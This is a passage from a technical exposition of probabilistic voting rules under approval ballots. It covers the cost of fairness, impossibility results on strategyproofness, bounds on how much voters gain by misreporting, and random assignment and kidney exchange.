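Outcome b has six approvals and gets 60%. Of the four voters left, three approve c, which gets 30%, and the last voter gives 10% to d. The mixture contains both b and c, so we can take 30% from each and give 30% each to a and d. The voter who approves only d then goes from 10% to 40%, and nobody else's probability changes. In the worst case, another mixture could multiply everybody's satisfaction probability by a factor of order $\log n$, but such cases need many outcomes. With ten outcomes, the factor can't exceed 2.3, however many voters there are.

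### What fairness costs in total satisfaction

Even an efficient mixture can have a much smaller sum of satisfaction probabilities than the utilitarian rule's mixture. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020) calculated the size of this gap in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*.

Even individual fair share can greatly reduce voters' total satisfaction. Suppose 110 voters choose among 100 outcomes. Eleven voters approve the same outcome, and each of the other 99 approves a different one. The utilitarian rule gives all the weight to the shared outcome, for a total of 11. Individual fair share reserves 1/110 of the weight for each of the 99, which leaves 1/10 for the shared outcome. The total is then 11 × 1/10 + 99 × 1/110 = 2, only 18% of the maximum. Michorzewski and colleagues use examples of this kind to show that when there are $m$ outcomes, no rule that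 satisfies individual fair share can guarantee more than $2/\sqrt{m}$ of the maximum.

One would expect stronger guarantees to cost more, but in the worst case they don't. Average fair share itself prevents the sum from falling too low. If the most popular outcome has $a_1$ supporters, they are entitled to an average of $a_1/n$, so their probabilities sum to at least $a_1^2/n$. Set these voters aside, take the outcome with the most supporters among the rest, and call their number $a_2$. Continuing until no voters are left gives

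$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i \;\ge\; \frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_m^2}{n}, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m = n.$$

The maximum possible sum is $a_1$. The ratio of the guaranteed sum to this maximum is lowest when $a_2, \dots, a_m$ all equal $a_1/(\sqrt{m}+1)$, where it equals $2/(\sqrt{m}+1)$. With 100 outcomes this is 2/11, the same as in the example. The Nash product rule satisfies average fair share, so it has this guarantee. Michorzewski and colleagues round the bound down to $2/\sqrt{m} - 2/m$.

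The conditional utilitarian rule has the same guarantee, although it fails average fair share. Its sum is never lower than that of the Nash product mixture, because the Nash product mixture is decomposable and the conditional utilitarian rule has the largest sum of any decomposable mixture. The egalitarian rule guarantees only $1/m$. In the example with 110 voters, it gives each outcome 1/100, for a sum of 1.1, or 10% of the maximum.

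The differences are smaller in ordinary cases. If four voters approve {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d} and {b,c,d}, the conditional utilitarian rule reaches 92% of the maximum sum, the Nash product rule 88% and the egalitarian rule 80%. Aziz and colleagues ran simulations for *Fair mixing* with 3 to 20 voters and 3 to 20 outcomes. They drew 100 sets of random ballots for each combination of sizes and recorded each rule's sum as a percentage of the maximum. The results for ten voters and ten outcomes follow.

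| Rule | Average | Lowest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 96% | 86% |
| Nash product | 91% | 78% |
| Random priority | 90% | 81% |
| Egalitarian | 76% | 43% |

With 20 voters and 20 outcomes, the conditional utilitarian rule averaged 96%, the Nash product rule 89% and the egalitarian rule 81%. Random priority took too long to compute for more than ten voters. Michorzewski and colleagues also found that the conditional utilitarian rule averaged above 95% in many of their own simulations, which included voters with similar tastes.

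An efficient rule can still have a low percentage here. The Nash product rule is efficient but scores below the conditional utilitarian rule, which is inefficient, because the Nash rule gives up some popular outcomes to help voters who have little. Fairness lowers the percentage more when voters form separate camps, and random ballots contain few real camps. With camps of six, three and one, every rule that satisfies unanimous fair share reaches only 77% of the maximum.

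*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020) measures the loss to the worst-off voter, by comparing the lowest satisfaction probability under each rule with the highest minimum that any mixture could achieve. Requiring individual fair share causes no loss by this measure, since the egalitarian rule satisfies it. Requiring unanimous fair share can cause an almost total loss, as it does for the club's lone Wednesday member. In general the worst-off voter may get as little as $2/n$ of the attainable minimum, and the Nash product rule never gives much less than that. A group that cares most about its worst-off member therefore has a strong reason to choose the egalitarian rule, though there is also a strong reason to avoid it if the group cares about total satisfaction instead.

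### The rules side by side

The next table gives worst-case figures for $n$ voters and $m$ outcomes. Aziz and colleagues collected them in their 2026 paper on approximate strategyproofness, except for the random priority row, which comes from *Fair mixing*. The efficiency column shows the factor by which another mixture could raise everyone's satisfaction probability. The next column shows the factor by which we would have to multiply the satisfaction probabilities to meet average fair share. A 1 means the rule fully meets the standard.

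| Rule | Efficiency | Average fair share | Weaker guarantee it meets in full | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | unlimited | none | yes |
| Egalitarian | 1 | order $m$ | individual fair share | no |
| Random priority | at least order $n/\ln n$ | not met | group fair share | yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | order $n^{1/3}$ | order $n$ | group fair share | yes |
| Fair utilitarian | 1 | order $n$ | group fair share | no |
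| Maximum payment | order $\log n$ | 2 | group fair share | no |
| Nash product | 1 | 1 | group fair share | no |

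## How much voters can gain by misreporting

None of the rules in the last table is efficient, strategyproof and fair to minorities at once, and no other rule can be. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2021 that every efficient and strategyproof rule leaves some voter with nothing in some election. Any rule that is efficient and even minimally fair will therefore sometimes reward lying, so it matters how much a voter can gain. Under the Nash product rule, a voter who lies always gets less than twice what they would get by reporting honestly.

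### How the impossibility grew stronger

The conflict is worse when voters rank or score the outcomes. Moulin recalls results by Gibbard (1977) and Lin Zhou (1990) showing that an efficient and strategyproof rule then cannot even be anonymous. A rule is anonymous if its result doesn't depend on which voter cast which ballot. The utilitarian rule has all three properties under approval ballots, so an impossibility theorem for approval ballots has to include a fairness requirement.

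Bogomolnaia and colleagues used individual fair share, the floor of $1/n$ per voter. Their 2005 theorem needs at least five voters and 17 outcomes, and covers only rules that are anonymous and neutral, where neutral means that the names of the outcomes don't matter. They conjectured that positive share would be enough for an impossibility, but could not prove it. They also did not know whether the theorem needs anonymity and neutrality.

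In 2015, Duddy reduced the number of outcomes needed for the impossibility to four by using a stronger fairness requirement, group fair share. Neither his number of voters nor his number of outcomes can be reduced further, because with at most four voters or at most three outcomes, the conditional utilitarian rule is always efficient and so meets every requirement.

### A proof with two elections

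Brandl and colleagues later found a much shorter argument that needs only positive share. With at least five voters and four outcomes, no anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategyproof rule guarantees every voter a positive satisfaction probability. The proof compares two elections that differ in one ballot, and the second is the five-voter example.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
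|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | {d} | {c,d} | {a,d} | {a,c} | {b,d} |
| Voter 3 lies | {d} | {c,d} | {a,b} | {a,c} | {b,d} |

If we swap the names of a and c in the honest ballots, voters 2 and 3 exchange ballots and nothing else changes. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore give a and c the same weight. Voter 4 approves only these two outcomes, so by positive share the weight on each is above zero. Voter 3 rejects c, so voter 3's satisfaction probability is below 1.

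Now voter 3 reports {a,b}. Swapping b and c exchanges voter 2's ballot with voter 5's and voter 3's with voter 4's, so b and c must have equal weight. An efficient mixture in the five-voter example gives zero weight to at least one of b and c, so both get zero and all the weight goes to a and d. Voter 3 really approves exactly a and d, so the lie raises voter 3's satisfaction probability to 1, and the rule is not strategyproof.

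The argument still works if we add voters who approve only d, or outcomes that nobody approves, so it covers all larger elections too.

Each rule from the previous section has to fail somewhere in these two elections. The table shows voter 3's true satisfaction probability.

| Rule | Honest | After the lie | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | voter 4 gets nothing |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.90 | 0.80 | b and c both get weight after the lie |
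| Fair utilitarian | 0.90 | 1 | the lie pays |
| Nash product | 0.87 | 1 | the lie pays |
| Egalitarian | 0.75 | 1 | the lie pays |

The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof here because it wastes some weight on b and c, which voter 3 does not want.

### Removing the symmetry assumptions

An asymmetric rule can be reasonable. For example, a committee might give its chair extra weight or favor the status quo. The two-election proof doesn't apply to such rules, because it relies on symmetry to derive equal weights.

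Brandl and colleagues closed this gap with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a long list of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. Geist and Peters explain the general method. If we fix the number of voters and outcomes, there are finitely many elections, and in principle we could check whether any possible rule satisfies every axiom. Checking the rules one by one would be hopeless, because six voters and four outcomes already allow $15^6$ elections, more than 11 million, and a rule has to make a choice in each. A SAT solver can rule out huge sets of choices at once.

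A solver works with true-or-false statements, but the weights in a mixture are real numbers. Efficiency and positive share can still be encoded, because they depend only on which outcomes get weight. Strategyproofness also depends on how much weight each outcome gets, so Brandl and colleagues replaced it with a weaker condition, which forbids a lie only if it takes a voter from partial to complete satisfaction. Using a weaker condition makes the impossibility result stronger. The solver showed that no rule satisfies all three conditions with six voters and four outcomes, and the proof goes through 386 elections.

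The proof starts from the ballots {a}, {b}, {a,c}, {b,c}, {a,d} and {b,d}. Positive share requires the rule to give weight to both a and b. The rule can't also give weight to both c and d, since moving equal amounts from c to a and from d to b would help the first two voters and hurt nobody. So the rule gives weight to only a and b, to a, b and c, or to a, b and d.

Suppose it adds d, and consider a second election in which the fifth voter approves {a,b,d} instead of {a,d}. Here b dominates d, so d gets nothing. If c got any weight, the fifth voter would be less than fully satisfied and could bring back the first election, where all the weight is on a, b and d, by claiming to approve only {a,d}. So c gets nothing either, which settles which outcomes get weight in the second election. That restricts a third election, and so on, until the restrictions contradict each other. A chain of 191 elections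 rules out the possibilities without d in the first election, and the other 195 cover the remaining one.

This confirmed the 2005 conjecture for six or more voters. (Neither theorem covers asymmetric rules with exactly five.) It also means that under any efficient rule with positive share, some voter in some election can become completely satisfied by lying. But the theorem covers gains as small as a rise from 99% to 100%, so it doesn't establish whether such lies are a serious problem.

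### Hiding what others will pay for

Under the Nash product rule, the typical lie is to hide approval of a popular outcome. When a voter reports that approval, much of their share goes to the popular outcome, though other people would have supported it anyway. By claiming to reject it, the voter can direct their whole share to other outcomes they approve and still benefit when the popular one is chosen.

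In the five-voter example, voter 2 approves c and d, and honest reporting puts a weight of 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d. If voter 2 reports only {c}, the weights become 1/6 on each of a and b and 1/3 on each of c and d. Voter 2's true satisfaction probability rises from 3/5 to 2/3, a gain of 11%. By symmetry, voter 5, who approves b and d, can gain just as much by reporting only {b}. The next table shows every voter's true satisfaction probability.

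| Who hides d | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| voter 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| voters 2 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Voters 2 and 5 each do better by hiding d, whatever the other does. But if both hide it, as in the last row, the weights are 2/5 on b, 2/5 on c and 1/5 on d. Voter 1 then loses two thirds of what honesty would have given, and the other four do exactly as well as under the honest mixture. The result is inefficient under the voters' true preferences because the rule is efficient only with respect to the ballots it receives.

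A group's average fair share depends only on its members' ballots and the total number of voters, so outsiders can't take it from an honest group by misreporting. Voter 1 falls to 1/5 but no lower. The loss comes from guarantees that voter 1 shares with the voters who misreport. On honest ballots, voters 1, 2 and 5 form a group entitled to an average of 3/5. When voters 2 and 5 leave d off their ballots, the three no longer qualify as a group.

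Larger electorates allow larger gains. Suppose 20 club members vote on which days to meet. Nine are free only on Mondays, and eight are free on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. The other three are free on Mondays and one other day, which is Tuesday for the first, Wednesday for the second and Thursday for the third. If everyone is honest, the Nash product rule holds about 57% of the meetings on Mondays and 14% on each of the other days, so each of these three members can attend 71%. If the first of them claims to be free only on Tuesdays, the rule puts 55% of the meetings on Mondays and 45% on Tuesdays, and that member can attend them all. The eight flexible members don't mind which of their three days the club uses, so one member who seems to be free only on Tuesdays is enough to make the rule move their whole share to that day.

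### More supporters, less weight

The same mechanism makes the Nash product rule fail monotonicity, so an outcome can lose weight because it gains a supporter. The ballots below produce the shares in Brandl and colleagues' nine-voter example. One voter approves {a}, one {a,b}, one {a,c}, two {b,d}, two {c,d} and two {b,c,d}. The rule puts 1/3 on a and 2/3 on d. Then the first voter decides that d is acceptable too.

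| First voter's ballot | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 66.7% |
| {a,d} | 17.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 65.8% |

The first voter no longer depends on a, so a's weight drops by almost half. That hurts the voters who approve {a,b} and those who approve {a,c}, and the rule compensates them by putting some weight on b and c. Every supporter of d except the first voter also approves b or c, so taking some weight from d does them little harm.

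The weight on d drops by less than one percentage point, but a voter can gain more than that by misreporting. A voter who approves {a,d} gets 83% by reporting both and 100% by hiding d.

If a rule is not monotonic, some voter can gain by misreporting. Suppose that a voter adds outcome x to a ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, a voter who truly approves x gains nothing by leaving it out, and one who truly rejects x gains nothing by putting it in. Adding the inequalities for these two conditions cancels everything except the weight on x, and shows that adding x to the ballot can't lower that weight. Monotonic rules can still be manipulable. The fair utilitarian and maximum payment rules are both monotonic, but voters can gain far more by misreporting under either of them than under the Nash product rule.

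### Turning liars away at the door

Hiding an approval pays only if the liar can still enjoy the hidden outcome. Often a club can prevent that by refusing entry to members who said they couldn't come. A cable channel can do the same with its subscribers, while a broadcaster that sends programs over the air can't. Aziz and colleagues call a rule excludable strategyproof if no lie pays under such a policy. If voter $i$ truly approves $A_i$ and reports $A'_i$, and $z'$ is the resulting mixture, the condition is

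$$U_i(\text{honest}) \;\ge\; \sum_{x \in A_i \cap A'_i} z'_x.$$

The liar gets credit only for outcomes that are both acceptable and on the reported ballot.

The egalitarian rule meets this condition. In the simplest example, three voters approve {a,b}, {b} and {c}, and the rule gives b and c half the weight each. If the first voter claims to approve only a, each outcome gets a third, and that voter, who enjoys both a and b, gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. If voters are excluded from outcomes they didn't claim to approve, the first voter gets only the 1/3 on a, which is less than the 1/2 from reporting honestly.

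This holds in general because the rule raises satisfaction from the bottom up. Suppose Ann hides some approvals and reaches a certain level of satisfaction on her false ballot. Any voters who end up below that level would get the same if she were honest. (If the rule could raise them under her honest ballot, blending a little of the honest-ballot mixture into the false-ballot one would already have raised them under the false ballot, while Ann stayed above them.) When the rule gets to Ann under her honest ballot, the false-ballot mixture is still available and gives her at least that level, so honesty does too.

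False approvals don't help either. They don't change what the voters below Ann's honest level get. Giving Ann more of what she truly wants would then push someone else below that level, and a rule that serves the worst-off first won't do this for a voter who now looks better off than she is.

The Nash product rule fails even this weaker condition. Aziz and colleagues constructed an election with 860 voters and four outcomes in which a voter gains by claiming to approve something unacceptable, and a computer search found another with 36 voters. In 2024 Moulin still listed as open the question of whether any efficient and excludable strategyproof rule satisfies unanimous fair share. So a club that can check attendance has a strategic reason to prefer the egalitarian rule, but would have to accept that this rule ignores the size of a group.

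### The most a lie can bring

In a May 2026 paper, Aziz and colleagues measure how much voters can gain by lying when such gains can't be ruled out. Their measure, the incentive ratio, is the largest factor by which a false ballot can multiply a voter's true satisfaction probability. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1.

For most of the fair rules, the ratio has no fixed limit. Under the maximum payment rule, suppose that 48 voters approve {b,c}, 47 approve {a}, three approve {a,b} and two approve {c}. Outcome b has 51 approvals and gets 51% of the weight, a gets 47%, and c gets the remaining 2%. If one of the two voters who want only c claims to approve a as well, a ties with b at 51 approvals. When the tie-break favors a, it gets 51%, and c gets the other 49% because all the remaining voters approve it. The false approval multiplies that voter's satisfaction by more than 24. Under the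 fair utilitarian rule, the ratio also grows in proportion to the number of voters.

The egalitarian rule's ratio grows with the number of outcomes. In one election with 16 voters and ten outcomes, a voter who approves seven of them gets 25% by reporting honestly and 100% by naming only one. With exclusion, the same lie would get the voter only 22%.

The Nash product rule's ratio is 2 for any number of voters and outcomes. The proof needs only the central inequality, by which switching from the chosen mixture to another multiplies the voters' satisfactions by factors that average at most 1. Let $p$ be the mixture the rule chooses when voter $i$ votes honestly, $q$ the mixture it chooses when $i$ lies, and $r$ the mixture it would choose without $i$.

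The lie can't do too much damage to the others. Applying the inequality to the false ballots and a switch from $q$ to $r$, and leaving out voter $i$, we get

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{U_j(r)}{U_j(q)} \le n.$$

These $n-1$ factors average at most $n/(n-1)$, so their geometric mean is also at most $n/(n-1)$. The factors from $r$ to $q$ are the reciprocals, so the geometric mean in that direction is at least $(n-1)/n$. The geometric mean from $p$ to $r$ is at least 1, because $r$ maximizes the product for everyone except $i$. The geometric mean from $p$ to $q$ is therefore at least $(n-1)/n$. The ordinary average is at least as large, so the others' factors add up to at least $(n-1)^2/n$.

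Now apply the inequality to the honest ballots and a switch from $p$ to $q$. All $n$ factors add up to at most $n$, so what remains for the liar is

$$\frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(p)} \;\le\; n - \frac{(n-1)^2}{n} \;=\; 2 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

(Aziz and colleagues get a limit of exactly 2 because they round the damage bound to $1/e$.) The limit holds for all concave utilities because the central inequality does. It also holds whatever the other voters report, so an honest voter always gets more than half of the most they could get by lying.

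Aziz and colleagues also show that no group can coordinate its lies so that every member more than doubles their satisfaction. By the steps above, $s$ liars increase their satisfaction by an average factor of at most $2 - s/n$. One member might still gain more with help from accomplices who gain little or nothing. *Fair mixing* notes that ruling out group lies altogether conflicts with efficiency, even without any fairness requirement.

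### Whether another rule could do better

A small example shows that a voter can come close to this limit. Six voters approve {v,b,c}, {v,a,c}, {v,a,b}, {w,a,b,c}, {w} and {w}. Every outcome has three supporters, so the voters' satisfaction probabilities add up to 3 under any mixture, and their product is largest when they are all equal. The rule puts 1/2 on v and 1/2 on w, which gives everyone 1/2. If the fourth voter hides their approval of w, the two voters who approve only w no longer share an approved outcome with anyone else, and w gets 1/3. Each of the other four voters now rejects exactly one of v, a, b and c, so the rule splits the remaining 2/3 equally, with 1/6 on each. The fourth voter truly approves a, b, c and w, so their satisfaction probability rises to 5/6. With $n$ voters, the same pattern multiplies the liar's probability by $2 - 2/n$, so with 100 voters it rises from 50%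 to 99%.

Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. Any rule that maximizes a sum $\sum_i g(U_i)$, where $g$ is increasing and strictly concave, like the square root, must also give everyone 1/2 on the honest ballots and treat v, a, b and c alike after the lie. Aziz and colleagues use this to prove that every such rule has a ratio of at least 2. This holds even for $g(x) = x^{0.99}$, which is almost the strategyproof utilitarian rule, because all outcomes here tie on approvals, so even the slightest curvature decides the result.

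They prove the same lower bound for every rule that satisfies average fair share. For example, in the club with 20 members, average fair share entitles the eight flexible members to at least 40% of the meetings on Tuesdays to Thursdays, so one of the last three members can attend at most 73% of meetings. If that member hides being free on Mondays, average fair share allows only one mixture, in which they can attend every meeting. Larger clubs of this kind bring the factor closer to 2.

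The bound also covers efficient rules that satisfy only group fair share, if they are anonymous and neutral and deleting an outcome with no weight doesn't change the result. Whether it holds for rules outside these three classes is an open question. The impossibility theorem shows only that an efficient rule with positive share has a ratio above 1, so a rule with a ratio of, for example, 1.5 might exist if it gave groups less protection.

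Mixing in a fixed distribution reduces the ratio, but it isn't a serious alternative. If a rule gives weight $1/(m+1)$ to the Nash product mixture and divides the rest equally among all $m$ outcomes, the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.33. With ten outcomes, voters then control only 9% of the decision.

### Lies in simulated elections

Worst cases may be rare, so Aziz and colleagues also simulated elections with ten outcomes and 10 to 100 voters. They drew 1,000 sets of ballots for every number of voters under each of three models. In the random model, each voter approves each outcome with 30% probability. In the spatial model, voters and outcomes are points in a ball, and voters approve nearby outcomes. In the ranking model, voters rank the outcomes similarly and approve a random number from the top. For every election, they tried every possible false ballot for every voter and recorded the largest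 gain. The table gives the average of these largest gains with 100 voters, followed by the share of elections in which at least one voter could gain.

| Rule | Random | Spatial | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 12% (100%) | 18% (100%) | 11% (100%) |
| Fair utilitarian | 17% (92%) | 14% (75%) | 10% (70%) |
| Egalitarian | 74% (97%) | 74% (100%) | 73% (99%) |
| Maximum payment | 152% (99%) | 79% (89%) | 29% (90%) |

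Under the Nash product rule, some voter could nearly always gain by lying, but not by much. The largest gain in the simulated elections was 64%. Despite its very bad worst case, the fair utilitarian rule did about as well on average, but one lie multiplied a voter's satisfaction by seven. Under the maximum payment rule, one lie multiplied it by 37.

These averages are for the voter with the most to gain in each election, so a typical voter would gain less. The liar also knew everybody else's ballot, which real voters seldom do, and Aziz and colleagues suggest that the effort of finding a profitable lie may often outweigh the gain. That argument is weakest for the typical lie under the Nash product rule, because people often know which outcomes are popular without seeing any ballots. The simulations also let only one voter lie at a time and recorded only that voter's gain. They therefore would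 not have captured the harm to voter 1 in the five-voter example, who lost two thirds of the share that honest voting would have given them because two others lied, even though the liars gained nothing.

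## Matching and assignment, where the conflict disappears

Fairness, efficiency and honest reporting conflict when everyone shares one outcome. In a closely related problem, each person needs their own object, place or partner. People still judge each possibility acceptable or unacceptable, and $U_i$ is still the chance of getting an acceptable one. But here one method is efficient and fair by almost any standard, and even groups can't benefit by coordinating their lies.

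Moulin and Bogomolnaia proved this in their 2004 *Econometrica* paper on random matching. The two sides of the market might be students and tutors. Everyone prefers an acceptable partner to no partner, and no partner to an unacceptable one. Assigning objects to people is the simpler case in which one side has no preferences.

### Three people and two objects

Suppose that persons 1 and 2 accept only object x, while person 3 accepts both x and y. If person 3 takes x, neither of the others will accept y. An efficient assignment therefore gives y to person 3 and x to one of the others. A lottery that gives x to person 1 with probability $p$ and to person 2 otherwise produces the profile $(p, 1-p, 1)$, and a fair coin produces $(1/2, 1/2, 1)$.

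The fair coin is best in a strong sense, because its profile of probabilities is Lorenz dominant. For any profile, let $L_k$ be the sum of the $k$ lowest probabilities. One profile Lorenz-dominates another if its $L_k$ is at least as large for every $k$ and larger for some $k$. A profile is Lorenz dominant if it Lorenz-dominates every other feasible profile. With the fair coin, the three sums are 1/2, 1 and 2. Any other value of $p$ gives a smaller first sum and the same second and third, and wasting an object can only lower the sums.

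In most pairs, neither profile passes this test against the other, because one has the higher minimum and the other the higher total. So there is usually no reason to expect a Lorenz-dominant profile to exist.

### Why assignment always has a dominant profile

The egalitarian rule, which raises the lowest probabilities first, always finds one here. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) describes a procedure for it that Katta and Sethuraman published in 2006. If the members of a group accept $d$ different objects between them, their probabilities of getting an acceptable object can't sum to more than $d$. The procedure finds the group with the fewest acceptable objects per member (the largest such group, if several tie) and sets each member's probability to that ratio. It then removes the group and its objects and repeats until everyone left can have an acceptable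 object for certain.

In the example, there is half an object per person for persons 1 and 2, and two thirds of an object per person for all three people. The first two are therefore the bottleneck. They each get 1/2, and person 3 gets y.

Each member of a bottleneck can always get the bottleneck's ratio of objects to members, because every smaller group inside it has at least as many objects per member as the whole. This is the same condition as group fair share, with objects in place of weights, and the argument that showed a mixture is decomposable also shows that the objects can be divided this way.

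The result is Lorenz dominant. After each step, the people removed so far hold every object that any of them accepts, so no other assignment can give them a larger total. When the $k$ lowest people are all the earlier bottlenecks plus half of the next one, consider the same earlier groups and the worse-off half of the next group in any other assignment. That half gets at most half of its group's total, so these $k$ people get at most the midpoint between the total for the earlier groups and the total with the whole next group included. The egalitarian profile maximizes both totals, and its $L_k$ is exactly halfway between them. The same argument works for any other fraction, and for the last group, whose members already have probability 1.

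*Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences* (Ortega, 2017) extends the result to people who can receive several objects, such as job candidates who want as many interviews as possible.

### Every formula chooses the same profile

Because the profile is Lorenz dominant, it also maximizes the Nash product. For any cap $c$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(U_i, c) = \min_{k}\,\bigl[L_k + (n-k)\,c\bigr],$$

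since the expression in brackets is smallest when $k$ is the number of people below the cap. A profile with the largest possible $L_k$ for every $k$ therefore maximizes this capped sum, whatever the cap. We can build any increasing concave function on the range from 0 to 1 by adding up positive multiples of capped functions and a constant, or as a limit of such sums. So the same profile maximizes the sum of logarithms, the sum of square roots and minus the sum of reciprocals. It also has the largest plain sum, though it may share that distinction with others.

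These formulas gave camps of six, three and one very different shares of a public decision, but in assignment nobody has to choose between them.

### Why groups can't gain by lying

Moulin and Bogomolnaia call the egalitarian mechanism group-strategyproof for each side of the market, meaning that people on one side can't gain by coordinating false reports. In assignment, it is fairly easy to show that no group can benefit all its members by lying.

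Suppose some group did gain by lying, and let $v$ be the lowest probability that any of the liars had under honest reports. Under those reports, the people at $v$ or below already held every object that any of them accepts, so if the liars among them gained, somebody else among them must have lost and fallen below $v$. But the procedure settles the lowest probabilities first, and the liars are never below $v$ under either set of reports. The bottlenecks below $v$ therefore contain only people whose reports stayed the same, so these bottlenecks are the same both times and nobody can have fallen below $v$.

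Assignment resembles the club that turns members away from meetings they said they couldn't attend, except that nobody has to enforce the exclusion. People who reject an object don't receive it, and they can't enjoy an object assigned to someone else.

The restriction to one side matters. If two students both want the only tutor, each is matched with probability 1/2 and the tutor is certain to be matched. By rejecting one student, the tutor can guarantee the other a place and still be certain of a match.

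### Why shared outcomes are different

In the five-voter example, the egalitarian rule gives everyone 1/2, while the Nash product rule gives two voters 0.4 and three voters 0.6. The sums of the lowest probabilities are as follows.

| Rule | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_3$ | $L_4$ | $L_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Nash product | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

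Neither profile dominates the other. No third profile can dominate both, because only the egalitarian profile has a minimum of 0.5, and its total is too low to dominate the other.

Every efficient matching serves the same number of people, whereas outcome d satisfies three voters and a, b and c satisfy two each. To prove this for assignment, suppose the second of two assignments serves more people than the first. If we link each person to the object they get in each assignment, every person and every object has at most one link from each assignment, so the links form separate chains and loops. The second assignment has more links in total, so it has more links in at least one chain. That chain runs from a person the first assignment leaves out to an object it leaves unused. Switching the chain to the second assignment's links serves one more person, and everyone else on it still has an acceptable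 object, so the first assignment was inefficient.

A lottery over efficient assignments is therefore always efficient ex ante, since any improvement would have to serve more people on average than the maximum. The inefficient coin toss between b and c can't occur here. Random priority, which is inefficient when outcomes are shared, is both efficient and strategyproof in this setting, but it can still treat people less equally than the egalitarian rule. If two people accept only x, one accepts x and y, and one accepts only y, random priority gives the first two a 5/12 chance each of being matched and the last two 7/12 each, while the egalitarian rule gives everyone 1/2.

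Even when every outcome satisfies the same number of voters, the egalitarian and Nash product rules can still choose different mixtures. Suppose five voters approve {a}, {a}, {b,c}, {b} and {c}. Every outcome satisfies exactly two of them, so every mixture is efficient. The egalitarian rule puts 1/3 on each outcome, while the Nash product rule puts 2/5 on a and 3/10 on each of b and c. Again, neither profile dominates the other.

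In a matching problem, if two sets of people can each be served and one set is larger, we can always add someone from the larger set to the smaller one without dropping anyone. (Mathematicians call a family of sets a matroid if it has this property and contains every subset of each of its sets.) The voting example lacks this property. Outcome b satisfies the third and fourth voters, but no outcome satisfies the first voter together with either of them, so satisfying the first voter means dropping both.

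### Kidney exchange

Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, applied these ideas to patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two such patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's. Approval ballots fit this problem unusually well. American surgeons told them that they were more or less indifferent between compatible kidneys from healthy living donors, because the transplants had about equal chances of survival. (European specialists put more weight on how closely the tissue types match.)

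Any patient might swap with any other, so the market no longer has two sides and patients compete in a new way. If three patients are all compatible with one another, only two can swap, so an equal lottery gives each a 2/3 chance. Roth and colleagues proved that the egalitarian profile is still Lorenz dominant. They also proved that patients do best by revealing every kidney they would accept and every donor they have. The proof doesn't cover all family motives, such as a wish to keep a sibling in reserve until a parent has tried to donate.

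Hospitals were more used to ranking patients by priority, and a fixed ranking is also efficient and strategyproof. Serving a high-priority patient never takes a transplant away from more than one lower-priority patient.

All this depends on limiting exchanges to two patients, a limit set for practical reasons. Surgeons perform all the operations in an exchange at once so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney, and even a two-way swap needs four surgical teams. If three-way exchanges are possible, efficient choices no longer all serve the same number of patients. Roth and colleagues give an example in which patient 1 can either swap with patient 4 or join a three-way exchange with patients 2 and 3.

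With three-way exchanges, the egalitarian and Nash product rules disagree again. The egalitarian rule gives each option a probability of 1/2. The Nash product rule chooses the three-way exchange with probability 2/3, so patient 4 has a 1/3 chance of a transplant. Without three-way exchanges the theorem would hold again, but fewer patients would receive transplants. In a database from Massachusetts General Hospital, 18% of patients with an incompatible donor could take part in two-way swaps, and 27% could receive a kidney if larger exchanges were allowed.

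Yılmaz (2011) added exchanges in which a donor gives a kidney to the general waiting list and, in return, the donor's own patient gets priority on that list. *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences* (2025) presents a strategyproof way to fill as many daycare or health-care places as possible when the institutions rank the applicants.

### Lotteries between equally good solutions

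Many organizations make such choices with integer programs, optimization problems whose variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for an applicant who gets a place and 0 for one who doesn't. Often several solutions are equally good, and the software returns one of them. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) shows how arbitrary that selection can be.

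In their example, a school has three places left. Two applicants are twins who will come only together, and three others apply alone. The school can take the twins and one other child, or the three others. With default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX rejected the twins whatever the order of the variables. A lottery can give every child a 60% chance by choosing the three others with probability 40% and each of the three possible groups of the twins and one other child with probability 20%.

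The Nash product rule also gives everyone 60% if the twins count as two voters. If they count as one, it gives them only 37.5% and the others 75%. The egalitarian rule gives 60% in both cases. The rules differ again when the twins count as one voter because that voter needs two places, even though the places are private.

Large programs can have too many optimal solutions to list. Demeulemeester and colleagues therefore start with a few, find the best lottery over those, and have the solver look for another optimal solution that would improve it. For the Nash product rule, the solver looks for the solution whose beneficiaries have the largest sum of $1/U_i$. If that sum doesn't exceed the number of people, the lottery is optimal for the rule and the search can stop. Random priority is faster. If the objective's original coefficients are whole numbers, adding bonuses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so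 on for people in a random order lets the solver find the random priority solution in a single run.

They tested the methods on kidney exchange and on scheduling jobs on one machine, where people care about how long the delay is. The egalitarian and Nash product rules did best on their measures of welfare. Random priority did reasonably well and took about as long as finding a single solution.

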